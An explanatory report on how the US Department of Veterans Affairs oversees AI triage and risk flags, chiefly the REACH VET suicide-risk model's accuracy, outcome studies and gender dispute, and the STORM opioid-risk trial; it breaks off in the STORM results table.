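# Safety oversight of AI triage and risk flagging in public health care and veterans' benefits

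## How triage and risk-flagging systems work, and who checks them

Public health services and benefits agencies use software to help decide which patients get extra attention, which claims move first and what evidence an official sees. Triage means sorting patients or claims by urgency or type so that each goes to the right queue. A risk flag is an alert that prompts staff to act when software predicts that a person's risk is above a set threshold. Safety oversight of these systems means finding out whether they sort and flag correctly, what happens to people when they don't, and whether anyone can make the agency fix the fault.

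The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, runs many triage and risk-flagging systems. General practices in England use online triage to sort patients' requests. The designs vary considerably, but most follow similar steps. Software takes in records such as diagnoses, prescriptions, service dates and a patient's own description of a symptom, and turns them into a score, category or summary. A threshold or rule selects some of the cases, and then a person or the software acts on the result. REACH VET, VA's suicide-risk model, identifies veterans in the top 0.1 percent of predicted risk so that staff can offer them help, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026).

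How much the last step protects people depends on who takes it. In the testimony *VA Disability Benefits*, Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress), defines a "human in the loop" as a person who reviews the system's output and makes the final decision. In end-to-end automation, the other extreme, software decides a claim and notifies the claimant with no human involved. VA's press secretary told Nextgov/FCW that staff always make the decisions about patient care. That offers some reassurance about the patients a system flags, but much less about those it overlooks, because staff get no prompt to make a decision about them.

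### Three kinds of software

Developers build a statistical risk model from old records in which the outcome is already known. They work out how strongly each item in the record, such as a past overdose or a recent hospital stay, was associated with the event they want to predict. The model applies those weights to current patients' records and gives each patient a score. The score describes how often people with similar records went on to have the event, so even a model that works as designed will give high scores to some patients who never have the event and low scores to some who do. A model can also do worse than designed, for example when a veteran gets most of their care elsewhere and has few entries for it to weigh. Accuracy can also fall after launch because patients, records or practice have changed. This problem, known as drift, produces no error message, so someone has to check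 for it.

Rules-based automation applies rules that people wrote in advance. Benefits files contain scans, forms and free text, so a program must first extract the facts the rules use, such as a diagnosis, a date of service or a test result. This extraction is often done with machine learning. One VA tool pre-fills parts of the memos on veterans' exposure to toxic substances, which take 30 to 60 minutes to complete by hand, according to the press secretary in Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). The tool does not decide the claim. VA's figures for the tool are 98.12 percent accuracy and more than 181,000 forms, as reported in Oliverio's *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026). If the percentage is the share of forms without errors, about 3,400 forms contained at least one error.

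Extraction errors of that sort tend to be scattered, whereas a faulty rule repeats its error every time it applies. The rule may have been right when written, since, as Thomas notes, VA has to keep updating its business rules as Congress and regulators change who is eligible. Inspectors found legal or procedural problems in almost every case in one set of automated decisions on claims by veterans' survivors. But an auditor can read a written rule, and once the fault is known, the agency can in principle find every claim the rule was applied to.

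A generative AI chat tool writes new text from a user's instruction (the prompt) and any material supplied with it. A doctor might paste in notes from a visit and ask for a summary. The tool doesn't use a threshold to flag patients, but it still selects what to include, and a hurried reader won't see what the summary leaves out. VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools for work with patient information.

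Chat tools can invent information, which researchers call hallucination, and they can omit it. Elham Asgari and colleagues measured both in a 2025 study of clinical documentation. The hallucination rate was 1.5 percent, and they judged 44 percent of the hallucinations to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The tool left out 3.5 percent of the sentences that held relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), cites these figures as a warning, though they come from the study's own setup and don't measure VA's tools. Multiplying the rates gives between 0.6 and 0.7 percent for major errors of each type. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because a clinician can spot an invented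 diagnosis by reading the summary but has to go back to the full record to notice a missing one. The output also varies with the wording of the prompt, so a tool that passes a test with one clinician's prompt may do badly with another's.

### Measuring a flag

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will overdose in the coming year, and a risk model flags 50 patients. (These numbers are invented.)

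| | Overdose | No overdose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to have the predicted event, here 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. Sensitivity is the number of flagged people who have the event divided by the total number of people who have it, here 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. The other ten people who overdose are false negatives, because they are among the 950 people the model did not flag for staff to call.

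Overall accuracy is a poor guide for rare events. This model classifies 950 of the 1,000 patients correctly, fewer than the 980 that a program flagging nobody would get right.

The clinic could lower the threshold so that the model flags 150 people and catches, say, 16 of the 20 overdoses. Sensitivity would rise to 80 percent, but positive predictive value would drop to about 11 percent, and staff would have to contact 100 more people to reach six more who are in danger. With the same model and the same records, moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other. The clinic may end up choosing a threshold based on how many calls its staff can make, before anyone has asked how many missed overdoses are acceptable.

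The trade-off is worse when the event being flagged is rare. VA uses a model to look for thieves who redirect veterans' payments to their own bank accounts. Thomas reports VA's estimate that only one or two in every 1,000 changes of bank details are fraudulent. If two in 1,000 were fraudulent, a model that caught both and wrongly flagged one in every hundred honest changes would flag about 12 changes, ten of them honest. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is bad, and whether it is tolerable depends on what happens after a case is flagged.

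When the software misses a case, the patient loses a chance of help. The miss is also nearly invisible because there is no flag to question, and the agency learns of it only by checking afterward who had been flagged. A needless flag takes up staff time and may lead to an unsettling phone call for the patient or make a prescriber more reluctant to prescribe. Staff who see too many needless flags may start to skim them, but a clinician who opens the chart can often correct a single one the same day.

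Wrongly denying a claim withholds money from someone with a legal right to it. It may also keep a veteran from getting VA health care, housing or job training, since veterans often need a disability rating from VA before they apply for these. The claimant knows about the denial and can appeal, which makes the error easier to see. But the claimant then has to do the work of correcting it, and depends on a letter that explains the decision properly. Only an audit is likely to find a wrong award, because the person who receives it has little reason to complain.

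### The department and its inventory

VA has a budget of $441 billion for fiscal year 2026 and about 450,000 staff, according to VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Its Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the country's largest integrated health care system, is responsible for risk flags on patients. The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which pays disability compensation and other benefits, is responsible for claims automation.

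VBA paid more than $195 billion in disability benefits alone in fiscal year 2025, to over 6.9 million veterans and family members. Its claims arrive in surges. When VA decided in 2010 to presume that certain diseases were connected to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, it had 260,000 new and previously denied claims to decide. The PACT Act of 2022, which widened benefits for veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards, brought another surge. These surges are a serious practical reason to automate, because slow decisions leave veterans without money.

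VA publishes a yearly inventory of its AI. The 2025 edition, published at the end of January 2026, has 367 entries. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, 138 were deployed, 21 were in pilots, 136 were not yet deployed and 72 were retired. That put 159 in some kind of use, so Oliverio overstated the number in June by describing all 367 as operating across the agency.

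Of those 159, 107 are in health. Benefits processing accounts for 28 of the full 367, and Nextgov/FCW found that most of the 28 were still in pre-deployment, so no more than 13 could have been in use. VA classifies 215 entries as high-impact AI, the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, health or safety.

The total rose from 40 in 2023 to 229 in 2024 and then to 367, according to Thomas's figures. Between the last two counts, deployed uses rose only from 130 to 138. Some of the earlier rise may reflect better record-keeping, since GAO had told VA in December 2023 to make the inventory follow federal instructions. The count is also a poor guide to how widely the tools are used. VA GPT, one of the two chat tools, is a single product with more than 95,000 users.

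### What the overseers can compel

The closest check on patient harm is VHA's own National Center for Patient Safety. The center dates from 1999, and its main goal is to reduce inadvertent harm to patients from their care, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. VHA staff report errors and near misses through a system shared with the Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 submissions a year. It depends on someone recognising that something went wrong, so it is better suited to reporting a wrong dose than a flag that never appeared. The center influences hospitals through VHA's management. According to a VA OIG review, a VHA directive requires every facility to perform safety analyses each year. Before the directive, the requirement came from memoranda that senior VHA officials sent to the regional directors.

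OIG is an independent body inside VA, with more than 900 staff and its own line in the department's budget. Federal law entitles it to all VA records on the department's programs and operations. If VA unreasonably refuses, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the department and summarises it for Congress; OIG reported no such refusals for the six months to March 2026. The U.S. Congress' *Strengthening Oversight for Veterans Act of 2021* (2022) gave OIG a temporary power to subpoena witnesses, which Congress extended in November 2025.

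OIG can get the evidence, but it can't order VA to switch a system off or rewrite a rule. It sends VA a draft report, VA replies with a plan, and OIG staff ask for a progress update every quarter. The team that wrote the report must agree in writing before OIG closes a recommendation. The aim is to close recommendations within a year, but on 31 March 2026 VA OIG counted 572 open, 152 of them for more than a year. Over a year, a model that runs monthly will produce twelve more lists, and a faulty rule will go on deciding claims. OIG's findings don't establish legal liability, so a report may give a veteran harmed by a system useful evidence but no remedy.

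GAO is outside the department and works for Congress, and its right to records has firmer legal backing. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* lets the head of GAO write to an agency that withholds a record, and the agency has 20 days to respond. GAO can then report the refusal to the President and Congress, and after another 20 days it can sue. Exceptions include foreign intelligence and records that other statutes protect. GAO can also subpoena records from people outside government where it has a legal or agreed right of access, which could matter when a contractor holds the details of a model.

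However, neither GAO nor OIG can compel an agency to act on its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026). The U.S. Code does require the head of an agency to tell Congress in writing, within 180 days, what the agency has done or plans to do about a GAO recommendation. Publicity and persistence still lead agencies to carry out many recommendations. By July 2026, VA had carried out 28 of the 43 that GAO had made on disability compensation since 2021.

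Congress is the overseer that can command agencies, by passing a law or attaching conditions to money. Its committees can also issue subpoenas, but they mostly rely on letters, requests for documents and briefings, and public hearings, the routine tools described in *Congressional Oversight Is Crucial for VA Accountability* by the watchdog group POGO. POGO argues that agencies take such requests far more seriously when both parties make them. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) held a hearing on VA's AI that September and took Thomas's testimony the following July. But Congress has its own stake in the outcome, because the PACT Act, which it passed, required VA to plan for faster and more accurate claims decisions and to include automated decision support in that plan.

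## REACH VET: the monthly suicide-risk flag for veterans

VHA has run REACH VET, short for Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment, nationally since 2017. The program's risk model runs once a month and had flagged more than 130,000 veterans by late 2025, according to Military.com's *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Much of what the public knows about the program comes from GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), which reviewed how VA manages veterans at high risk of suicide, as a 2020 law required.

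Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that 6,407 veterans died by suicide in 2022. Almost half had used neither VHA nor VBA services, so a model that uses VHA records could not have flagged them. Screening patients for suicidal thoughts misses many others. In *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, the VA researcher John McCarthy notes that 72 percent of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative.

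### How a veteran gets onto the list

Researchers from VA and the National Institute of Mental Health began work on the model in 2013. They compared the records of every VHA patient who had died by suicide over three years with a 1 percent sample of the patients who survived each month, looking for the combination of facts that best separated the two groups. Their first version used 381 variables. In the records they had held back for testing, patients in the top 0.1 percent of predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate.

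A model of that size was hard to run across the whole health service. Ronald Kessler, a professor of health care policy at Harvard, helped VA cut it to 61 variables with penalised regression, a method that shrinks the weights of weak predictors and drops many entirely. The smaller model predicted about as well as the larger one. Kessler told Government Executive that adding variables improves accuracy at first, but accuracy then levels off and eventually falls.

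The model that VHA adopted is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆₁x₆₁

Each x is one item from a veteran's record, for example 1 for an emergency visit in the past month and 0 for none. Each b is the weight the developers estimated for that item, and p is the predicted chance that the veteran will die by suicide in the next 30 days. A hypothetical weight of 0.7 would roughly double the odds, and a negative weight would lower them. VHA kept the 2017 weights until it replaced the model in June 2025, so the model could not correct for drift during those eight years.

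The 61 variables include age, sex, race, region, marital status and disability rating. Others record suicide attempts in the past one, six and 18 months, diagnoses such as depression and bipolar disorder, prescriptions for opioids and sedatives, homelessness, and how often the veteran has been in hospital or an emergency department. A few look odd, such as arthritis, lupus and statin prescriptions. According to GAO, VHA explained that the method searched for the best small combination of predictors. The list doesn't show that any variable on it causes suicide, or that the variables left out don't matter. It also has three interaction terms, which carry extra weight when two facts occur together. Two of these, for divorced men and widowed men, later became the center of a dispute.

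Each month VHA staff run the model on everyone who has used VHA care in the previous two years. They rank patients separately at each of about 140 facilities and put the top 0.1 percent on that facility's list. At the seven facilities GAO examined, the list for June 2021 had between 16 and 46 names. Because the cut-off is a share of patients and not a level of risk, the list stays about the same length whether overall risk rises or falls. A veteran flagged at one facility might not be flagged with the same score at another where the patients are sicker.

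### What staff do with it

Each facility has a REACH VET coordinator, who opens the list on an internal dashboard. The coordinator has a week to choose a clinician for each newly flagged veteran, notify that clinician and record that both steps are done. If the veteran already has a mental health provider, the coordinator chooses that provider. Otherwise, the coordinator usually chooses someone from the primary care or mental health staff. Over the following week, the clinician should check the veteran's record for gaps such as missed appointments, contact the veteran and write a note.

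The clinician has to tell veterans that their statistical risk is raised. Matthew Miller, VA's executive director of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that these conversations have no script and that staff offer resources and ask the veteran what would help. The flag doesn't trigger any particular treatment. A veteran might get a specialist appointment or a safety plan, which is a list of coping strategies written with the clinician. If the same veteran is on the next month's list, the clinician decides whether to make contact again.

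VHA tracks these steps through the notes that staff enter. McCarthy gives the following rates for flagged veterans.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to reach the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Share of those attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

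Staff reached about 32 percent of flagged veterans at the start, 61 percent at the end of 2018 and 88 percent in September 2021, based on multiplying the last two rows. That is a large improvement, although a completed note shows that somebody took the step but gives little indication of how well they did it. Some suicide prevention coordinators told reporters that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who didn't respond.

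### How many suicides the flag catches

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) applied the 2017 weights to patients' records from five months of 2018. They checked who died by suicide in the 30 days after each scoring date. The table uses their monthly averages.

| | Died by suicide within 30 days | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
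| Flagged | 3.4 | 6,273 | 6,276 |
| Not flagged | 175.6 | 6,270,657 | 6,270,833 |
| Total | 179 | 6,276,930 | 6,277,109 |

Positive predictive value is 3.4 out of 6,276, or 0.054 percent, so about one flagged veteran in 1,850 died by suicide within the month. Sensitivity is 3.4 out of 179, or 1.9 percent. The model had not flagged the other 98.1 percent of the veterans who died.

Because suicide is so rare in any one month, even a list of 6,276 veterans that included all 179 of these veterans would have a positive predictive value of less than 3 percent. A random list of the same size would have included one of them about every five or six months, so the model did roughly 19 times better than chance.

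The low sensitivity is harder to excuse, because the list had 35 times as many places as there were deaths. But it was publicly known, since the 2017 paper that introduced the 61-variable model reported a sensitivity of 2.2 percent, and Kessler told Government Executive it was 2 to 3 percent. VA's 2018 suicide prevention strategy acknowledged that outreach to relatively few high-risk people could not significantly reduce the overall veteran suicide rate.

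The 30-day window also makes the flag look less informative than it is. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) followed 30,288 flagged veterans for six months, and 84 of them (0.28 percent) died by suicide, about five times the 30-day figure. But among unflagged veterans just below the cut-off, in the next 0.2 percent of patients, 0.16 percent died by suicide over six months, more than half the rate in the flagged group. The true gap is probably smaller still, because McCarthy and colleagues excluded anyone from the lower group who moved into the top tier during the following six months.

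The model performs much better when the outcome includes suicide attempts. Harris and colleagues counted an average of 2,236 attempts and deaths a month, of which about 325 involved flagged veterans. That gives a positive predictive value of 5.2 percent and a sensitivity of 14.5 percent, so the model still missed 85.5 percent of the events. The developers trained it to predict deaths, but it found attempts far more often. This may be partly because VHA can count an attempt only if somebody records it, and the model tends to flag veterans who are in frequent contact with VHA.

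Harris and colleagues note that REACH VET was already running in 2018, so outreach may have prevented some deaths and attempts among flagged veterans and made the model look less accurate. They think this effect was minimal. They also had to reconstruct the scores because the originals were not available. They appear to have ranked all patients in one national list, whereas VHA ranks them by facility, so their 6,276 patients are not exactly the ones staff contacted. A national list selects the highest scores anywhere, which probably makes the model look slightly more accurate. These effects are far too small to close a gap of 98 percent.

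England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence is more cautious about such tools. It advises against using prediction models to judge whether someone who has self-harmed will do so again, partly because the models predict poorly. The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025) notes that this advice rests on a review of only two studies. REACH VET is easier to defend than a tool that decides who gets treatment, because veterans outside the top 0.1 percent still have VHA's ordinary suicide screening and care.

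### Whether clinicians already knew

VHA defends the flag mainly by arguing that it finds people other methods miss. Staff can put their own warning in a patient's record when they judge the patient to be at high risk of suicide. GAO compared those warnings with the REACH VET lists from February 2017 to June 2021. Of the 98,814 veterans the model flagged, 74,888 (76 percent) had no earlier warning from staff.

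This shows that the model and the clinicians selected different people, but it doesn't show that the model was right about them. Only 5,438 of the 74,888 received a staff warning later in the period. For the other 93 percent, either nobody looked closely enough or a clinician looked and did not judge the danger high enough for a warning. GAO's count doesn't distinguish risks that clinicians overlooked from needless flags.

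Officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the flagged veterans because those veterans were in care. Of 351,234 flags in the period, 72 percent went to veterans whom the model had flagged before, and it flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. VA officials said repeat flags were expected because the model uses 24 months of records, which change little from month to month.

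Both sides can be right, since a veteran can see VHA doctors every week without being asked about suicide. One official thought REACH VET most helped veterans who come in for medical treatment but have no contact with mental health services. The official gave the example of newly diagnosed cancer patients, whom the model flags because they use a lot of hospital care.

The flag may add little for many others. VHA's unpublished internal evaluations found that the model may mostly identify veterans who already receive the most intensive mental health care. VHA officials told GAO that the program might do more good if it focused on high-risk patients who were disengaging from treatment, and proposed a randomised evaluation of that approach.

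Kessler favours a model applied only to recently hospitalised patients. He told Government Executive that it would find three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide, for the same money and effort. This claim is about his own continuing research. If it holds up, sensitivity would still be below 10 percent, and VHA would be directing even more of its outreach to people whom hospital staff had just seen.

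### Whether the program helps

A flag that misses most deaths could still be worth having if it helps the veterans it identifies. Any benefit is hard to measure because the model tends to flag veterans when they are doing badly. Someone flagged after a suicide attempt and a hospital stay will often be doing better six months later, with or without a phone call. A randomised trial would separate the programme's effect from this recovery. VA ran one for STORM, its opioid-risk flag, but introduced REACH VET nationally without one.

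McCarthy and colleagues instead ran the model on old records to find the veterans it would have flagged between March 2014 and December 2015, before the program existed. They compared these veterans with those flagged between March 2017 and December 2018, looking at how each group changed from the six months before the flag date to the six months after. VHA care had changed in other ways between the two periods, so they also tracked veterans just below the cut-off in both periods. They used the records of 173,313 people in this design, known as triple differences.

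Under REACH VET, the share of flagged veterans with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points, compared with 4 points among veterans just below the cut-off, a difference of 6 points. In the period before the program, the corresponding falls were 7 and 3 points, a difference of 4. Subtracting 4 from 6 leaves an apparent program effect of a 2-point reduction.

After McCarthy and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the estimate rose to 5 points (95 percent confidence interval, 3 to 6). They describe this as a 5 percent reduction, and later papers repeat the phrase, but the number is a difference in percentage points. Adjusting for two characteristics more than doubled the estimate, which is a reason to be cautious about its exact size.

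The other benefits were modest. Flagged veterans completed 0.31 more outpatient appointments each over six months. They had 0.08 fewer mental health admissions each and slightly fewer days with an emergency visit. Those with no safety plan in the previous two years were about 8 percentage points more likely to get one. The number of outpatient mental health visits didn't change detectably.

The design assumes that the groups followed parallel trends before the flag date. McCarthy and colleagues found that on most measures the trends were not quite parallel, even after the extra comparison, though the remaining differences were close to zero. The study could also understate the program's benefit. Staff who watch a patient more closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, and the study covers the program's first two years, when staff were reaching between a third and three-fifths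 of the veterans on the list.

McCarthy and colleagues found no association between the program and suicide deaths within six months. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, used a longer follow-up and included veterans flagged up to June 2021. They had 266,246 observations at six months and 178,048 at 24 months. They calculated hazard ratios comparing the death rate of veterans in the top risk tier with that of veterans just below it. Over 24 months, the ratio for suicide was 1.58 before the program and 1.46 during it. Dividing 1.46 by 1.58 gives 0.92, the estimate of the program's effect, where 1 would mean no effect.

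The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 1.24, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of almost a third in suicides in this group to a rise of about a quarter. The estimates at six and 12 months were 1.18 and 1.25, and their intervals also included 1. Dent and colleagues found no association between the program and deaths from all causes either. They acknowledge that their study was too small to detect a modest effect on suicide. The result therefore does not prove that REACH VET saves nobody, but after two studies there is still no evidence that it saves lives.

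Dent and colleagues suggest why attempts might fall without a fall in deaths. Compared with people who survive an attempt, those who die are more often male, tend to be older and in worse physical health, and use more lethal methods. The program may be less effective for this group.

REACH VET's accuracy limits how many suicides it could prevent. At the 2018 rate, if staff had prevented every suicide among flagged veterans in the 30 days after scoring, they would have saved about 41 people in a year when some 2,150 VHA patients died by suicide. The number would be higher if the protection lasted longer than a month.

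Some public claims go beyond the studies' findings. David Shulkin, who pushed for the program as head of VHA and then as VA secretary, told Government Executive that later research had shown it was saving veterans' lives. VA's chief technology officer, Charles Worthington, was more careful, telling Congress that the program had improved outpatient care and reduced suicide attempts, which is what McCarthy and colleagues found.

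### The dispute over women and race

*V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (The Fuller Project, published on the news site The Markup in May 2024) reported that the model gave extra weight to being divorced or widowed for men, but gave no such weight to any group of women. Being a White man also raised the score. The model left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service) and intimate partner violence, both of which researchers have linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women tell VA's screening program that they experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men. Government Executive (2024) reported that Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' organization, had already recommended that VA add both factors.

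Miller replied that VA had weighed military sexual trauma against hundreds of other variables and left it out because others predicted suicide more strongly. Being a man, especially a White man, predicted suicide better than the clinical factors known to affect women. Miller said divorce and widowhood predicted suicide among men but not among women.

Critics were not persuaded. Meredith Broussard, a researcher at New York University, said that when an algorithm seems to favor a majority group, the math is most likely reproducing systemic bias. Joy Ilem of Disabled American Veterans pointed out that VA's own researchers had found different risk factors in women and men. The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24 percent between 2020 and 2021, four times the rise among men.

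Miller may well be right about the statistics but doesn't answer the complaint. The developers chose variables by how much they improved prediction across all patients, more than nine in ten of whom are men. A factor that matters a great deal to women's risk can therefore add very little to overall accuracy and be left out. Women made up 7 percent of the flagged veterans in the 2021 study by McCarthy and colleagues, and about 9 percent of VHA patients in 2024, according to The Fuller Project. A gap of that size isn't evidence of unfairness on its own, because men do have a higher suicide rate and any accurate model would reflect it.

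Better evidence would be the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value, measured separately for women and men. Too few flagged women die each year to measure these quickly from deaths alone. If about 41 flagged veterans a year die within 30 days of scoring and 7 percent of them are women, that is about three women a year. Counting attempts as well as deaths would give about 270 events a year among flagged women, enough for a useful comparison.

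In April 2022, GAO listed VHA studies that were under way on whether the model's accuracy and the program's effects differed by age, sex and race. But when The Fuller Project asked in 2024 for data on the veterans the model had flagged, VA declined, and a spokesperson said it would share its dashboard figures only in response to a freedom of information request.

### A test with veterans in the legal system

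The model's 61 variables also omit legal involvement, such as recent arrests, court cases or prison terms. In the 2018 data, veterans with this history had about two and a half times the suicide rate of VHA patients overall. Harris and colleagues found that the model still flagged them often. They made up 0.8 percent of patients but 11.8 percent of the flagged group, presumably because many of them had risk factors the model does include, such as homelessness and substance use.

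The model was also somewhat more accurate for these veterans. Its sensitivity for attempts and deaths together was 28 percent, about twice the figure for all patients, and its positive predictive value was 6.8 percent. It missed 82.4 percent of deaths, but that estimate is imprecise because the group had only three or four deaths a month (95 percent confidence interval, 57 to 97 percent).

Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, tried to improve on this with data from 2021. They first estimated new weights from all VHA patients, this time to predict attempts and deaths together. They then did the same using only veterans with legal involvement, and finally added four predictors that clinicians had suggested for this group: family discord, severe pain, a positive suicide screen and a past attempt that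 caused injury.

| Model, tested on veterans with legal involvement | Positive predictive value | Events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all patients | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained on this group only | 12.4% | 52.7% |
| Trained on this group, with four added predictors | 12.1% | 53.6% |

The differences between the rows are not statistically significant. In an earlier check, Meerwijk and colleagues had simply added a variable for legal involvement, and it changed nothing. All three models did better than the original had on 2018 data, possibly in part because they were trained on attempts as well as deaths. But Meerwijk and colleagues tested each model on the same records they had used to fit it, which makes any model look better. They also defined legal involvement more broadly than the 2018 study did.

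The experiment is relevant to the argument about women because it shows that adding a group's known risk factors to a model doesn't necessarily help it identify at-risk members of that group. The existing variables may already contain most of the same information. Adding military sexual trauma could still help, but VA would have to measure accuracy among women before and after the change to find out.

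### Version 2.0

VHA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new model includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*. Evan Carey, acting director of VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, told lawmakers that September that the update was meant to keep the model performing well at identifying the veterans at highest risk.

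Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarises the developers' 2026 paper on the model in *BMJ Mental Health*. The developers used records of more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors, including facts about the area where a veteran lives. They used ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models, instead of a single regression. According to the summary, version 2.0 identifies more cases, concentrates risk more strongly in the flagged group and performs equitably across demographic groups. The summary gives no figures for these claims, overall or for women, men or any racial group, so it doesn't settle the 2024 dispute.

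If version 2.0 flagged three times as many of the veterans who die by suicide as its predecessor did, with a list of the same length, it would still miss about 94 percent of these suicides. VA researchers are looking for further improvements. In *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of adding information from the text of clinicians' notes.

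Version 2.0 is also harder for outsiders to inspect. Reporters could read the earlier list of 61 variables and notice the words "divorced and male". The new version combines several models and uses 650 predictors, so a similar list would reveal much less about how it treats a particular group. Dropping race doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because where people live can indicate their race. Critics will depend much more on VA publishing the model's accuracy for each group.

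No study of outcomes for veterans flagged by version 2.0 appears to have been published yet. Both outcome evaluations that McCarthy lists cover version 1.0, and neither includes anyone flagged after June 2021. Results on deaths will take years. Dent and colleagues published in July 2025 using death certificate data that ended in 2021, and a 24-month follow-up of the veterans whom version 2.0 flagged in its first year can't finish before mid-2028. VA could report much sooner on attempts, appointments and safety plans, which its own staff record.

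## STORM: the opioid-risk flag tested in a randomised trial

VHA's separate risk flag for patients with opioid prescriptions, the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM), predicts which of them will have an overdose or a suicide-related event. Since 2018 VHA has required teams of clinicians to review the patients with the highest scores. It introduced part of that requirement as a randomised trial, so the evidence on STORM is stronger than the before-and-after comparisons behind REACH VET. The trial team found lower mortality among the patients whose reviews became mandatory. A later analysis of the trial found higher mortality among patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction).

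### From the score to the team review

STORM's developers used records from 2010 and 2011 to work out which factors tended to come before an overdose or self-harm. The model estimates, as a percentage, each patient's risk of such an event within a year. Its inputs include age, gender, mental health and substance use diagnoses, opioid dose, earlier overdoses, past detoxification and emergency visits. The scores update every night.

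The developers estimated that flagging the 100,000 patients with the highest scores (8.8 percent of the total) would catch 50.2 percent of those who went on to have an event. *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), a profile by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports these figures and an error rate of 7.9 percent. If, as seems likely, that rate is the share of patients without an event whom the model would wrongly flag, about 12 percent of flagged patients would go on to have an event.

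STORM does far better than REACH VET on both measures, but its prediction task is easier. It covers a year instead of 30 days, counts overdoses and suicide attempts as well as deaths, and in this estimate flags a much larger share of patients.

Next to the score, the dashboard lists the patient's risk factors and the precautions that clinical guidelines recommend, and shows which precautions the patient has already received. These precautions include naloxone (a drug that reverses an opioid overdose), urine drug tests, a suicide safety plan and pain treatments other than opioids. The dashboard also shows upcoming appointments and the patient's other clinicians, because these patients often see several clinicians who may not be in touch with each other.

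In March 2018 VHA issued a notice requiring each medical center to set up a team to review every patient STORM rated very high risk. Each team must have a lead from the facility and someone from its addiction or mental health service, and it can call on specialists in pain, pharmacy or primary care. The team goes through the patient's risks, prescriptions and precautions and records the review. It can then change the treatment itself or send recommendations to the patient's own clinicians. Restricting opioids for everyone would have been simpler but could have left patients in pain or driven them away from VHA care.

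### A trial built into the rollout

At first, "very high risk" meant a predicted risk above 16.56 percent, which covered about the top 1 percent of patients nationally. VHA planned to lower the threshold to 6.09 percent, which would cover about the top 5 percent, and decided at random when each medical center would make the change. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually adopts the new policy, and researchers compare sites that have switched with those still waiting.

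All 140 centers began with the higher threshold in April 2018. A randomly chosen group switched to the lower threshold on 12 February 2019, and the rest switched on 13 August 2019. Between those dates, a patient with a score of 8 percent would have been due a team review at some centers but not at others.

The trial team studied 44,042 patients with scores between the two thresholds. Of these, 11,845 entered the study after their center had switched and 32,197 before. The team followed each patient for up to 127 days and stopped in March 2020, when the pandemic began to change how patients used VHA care.

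Clinicians at every center could see STORM's scores throughout the trial, so it measured the effect of labelling a patient very high risk and requiring a review, not the effect of having the software. The trial also can't show that STORM selects patients for review better than a simpler rule would, because no center reviewed a list compiled another way. Patients in the top 1 percent were due a review at every center from the start, so the trial provides no evidence on whether reviews help those at greatest risk.

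### Deaths, overdoses and reviews

| Within 127 days | Review not required | Review required | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team review recorded | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.1 (3.64 to 7.23) |
| Any serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | No significant difference |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

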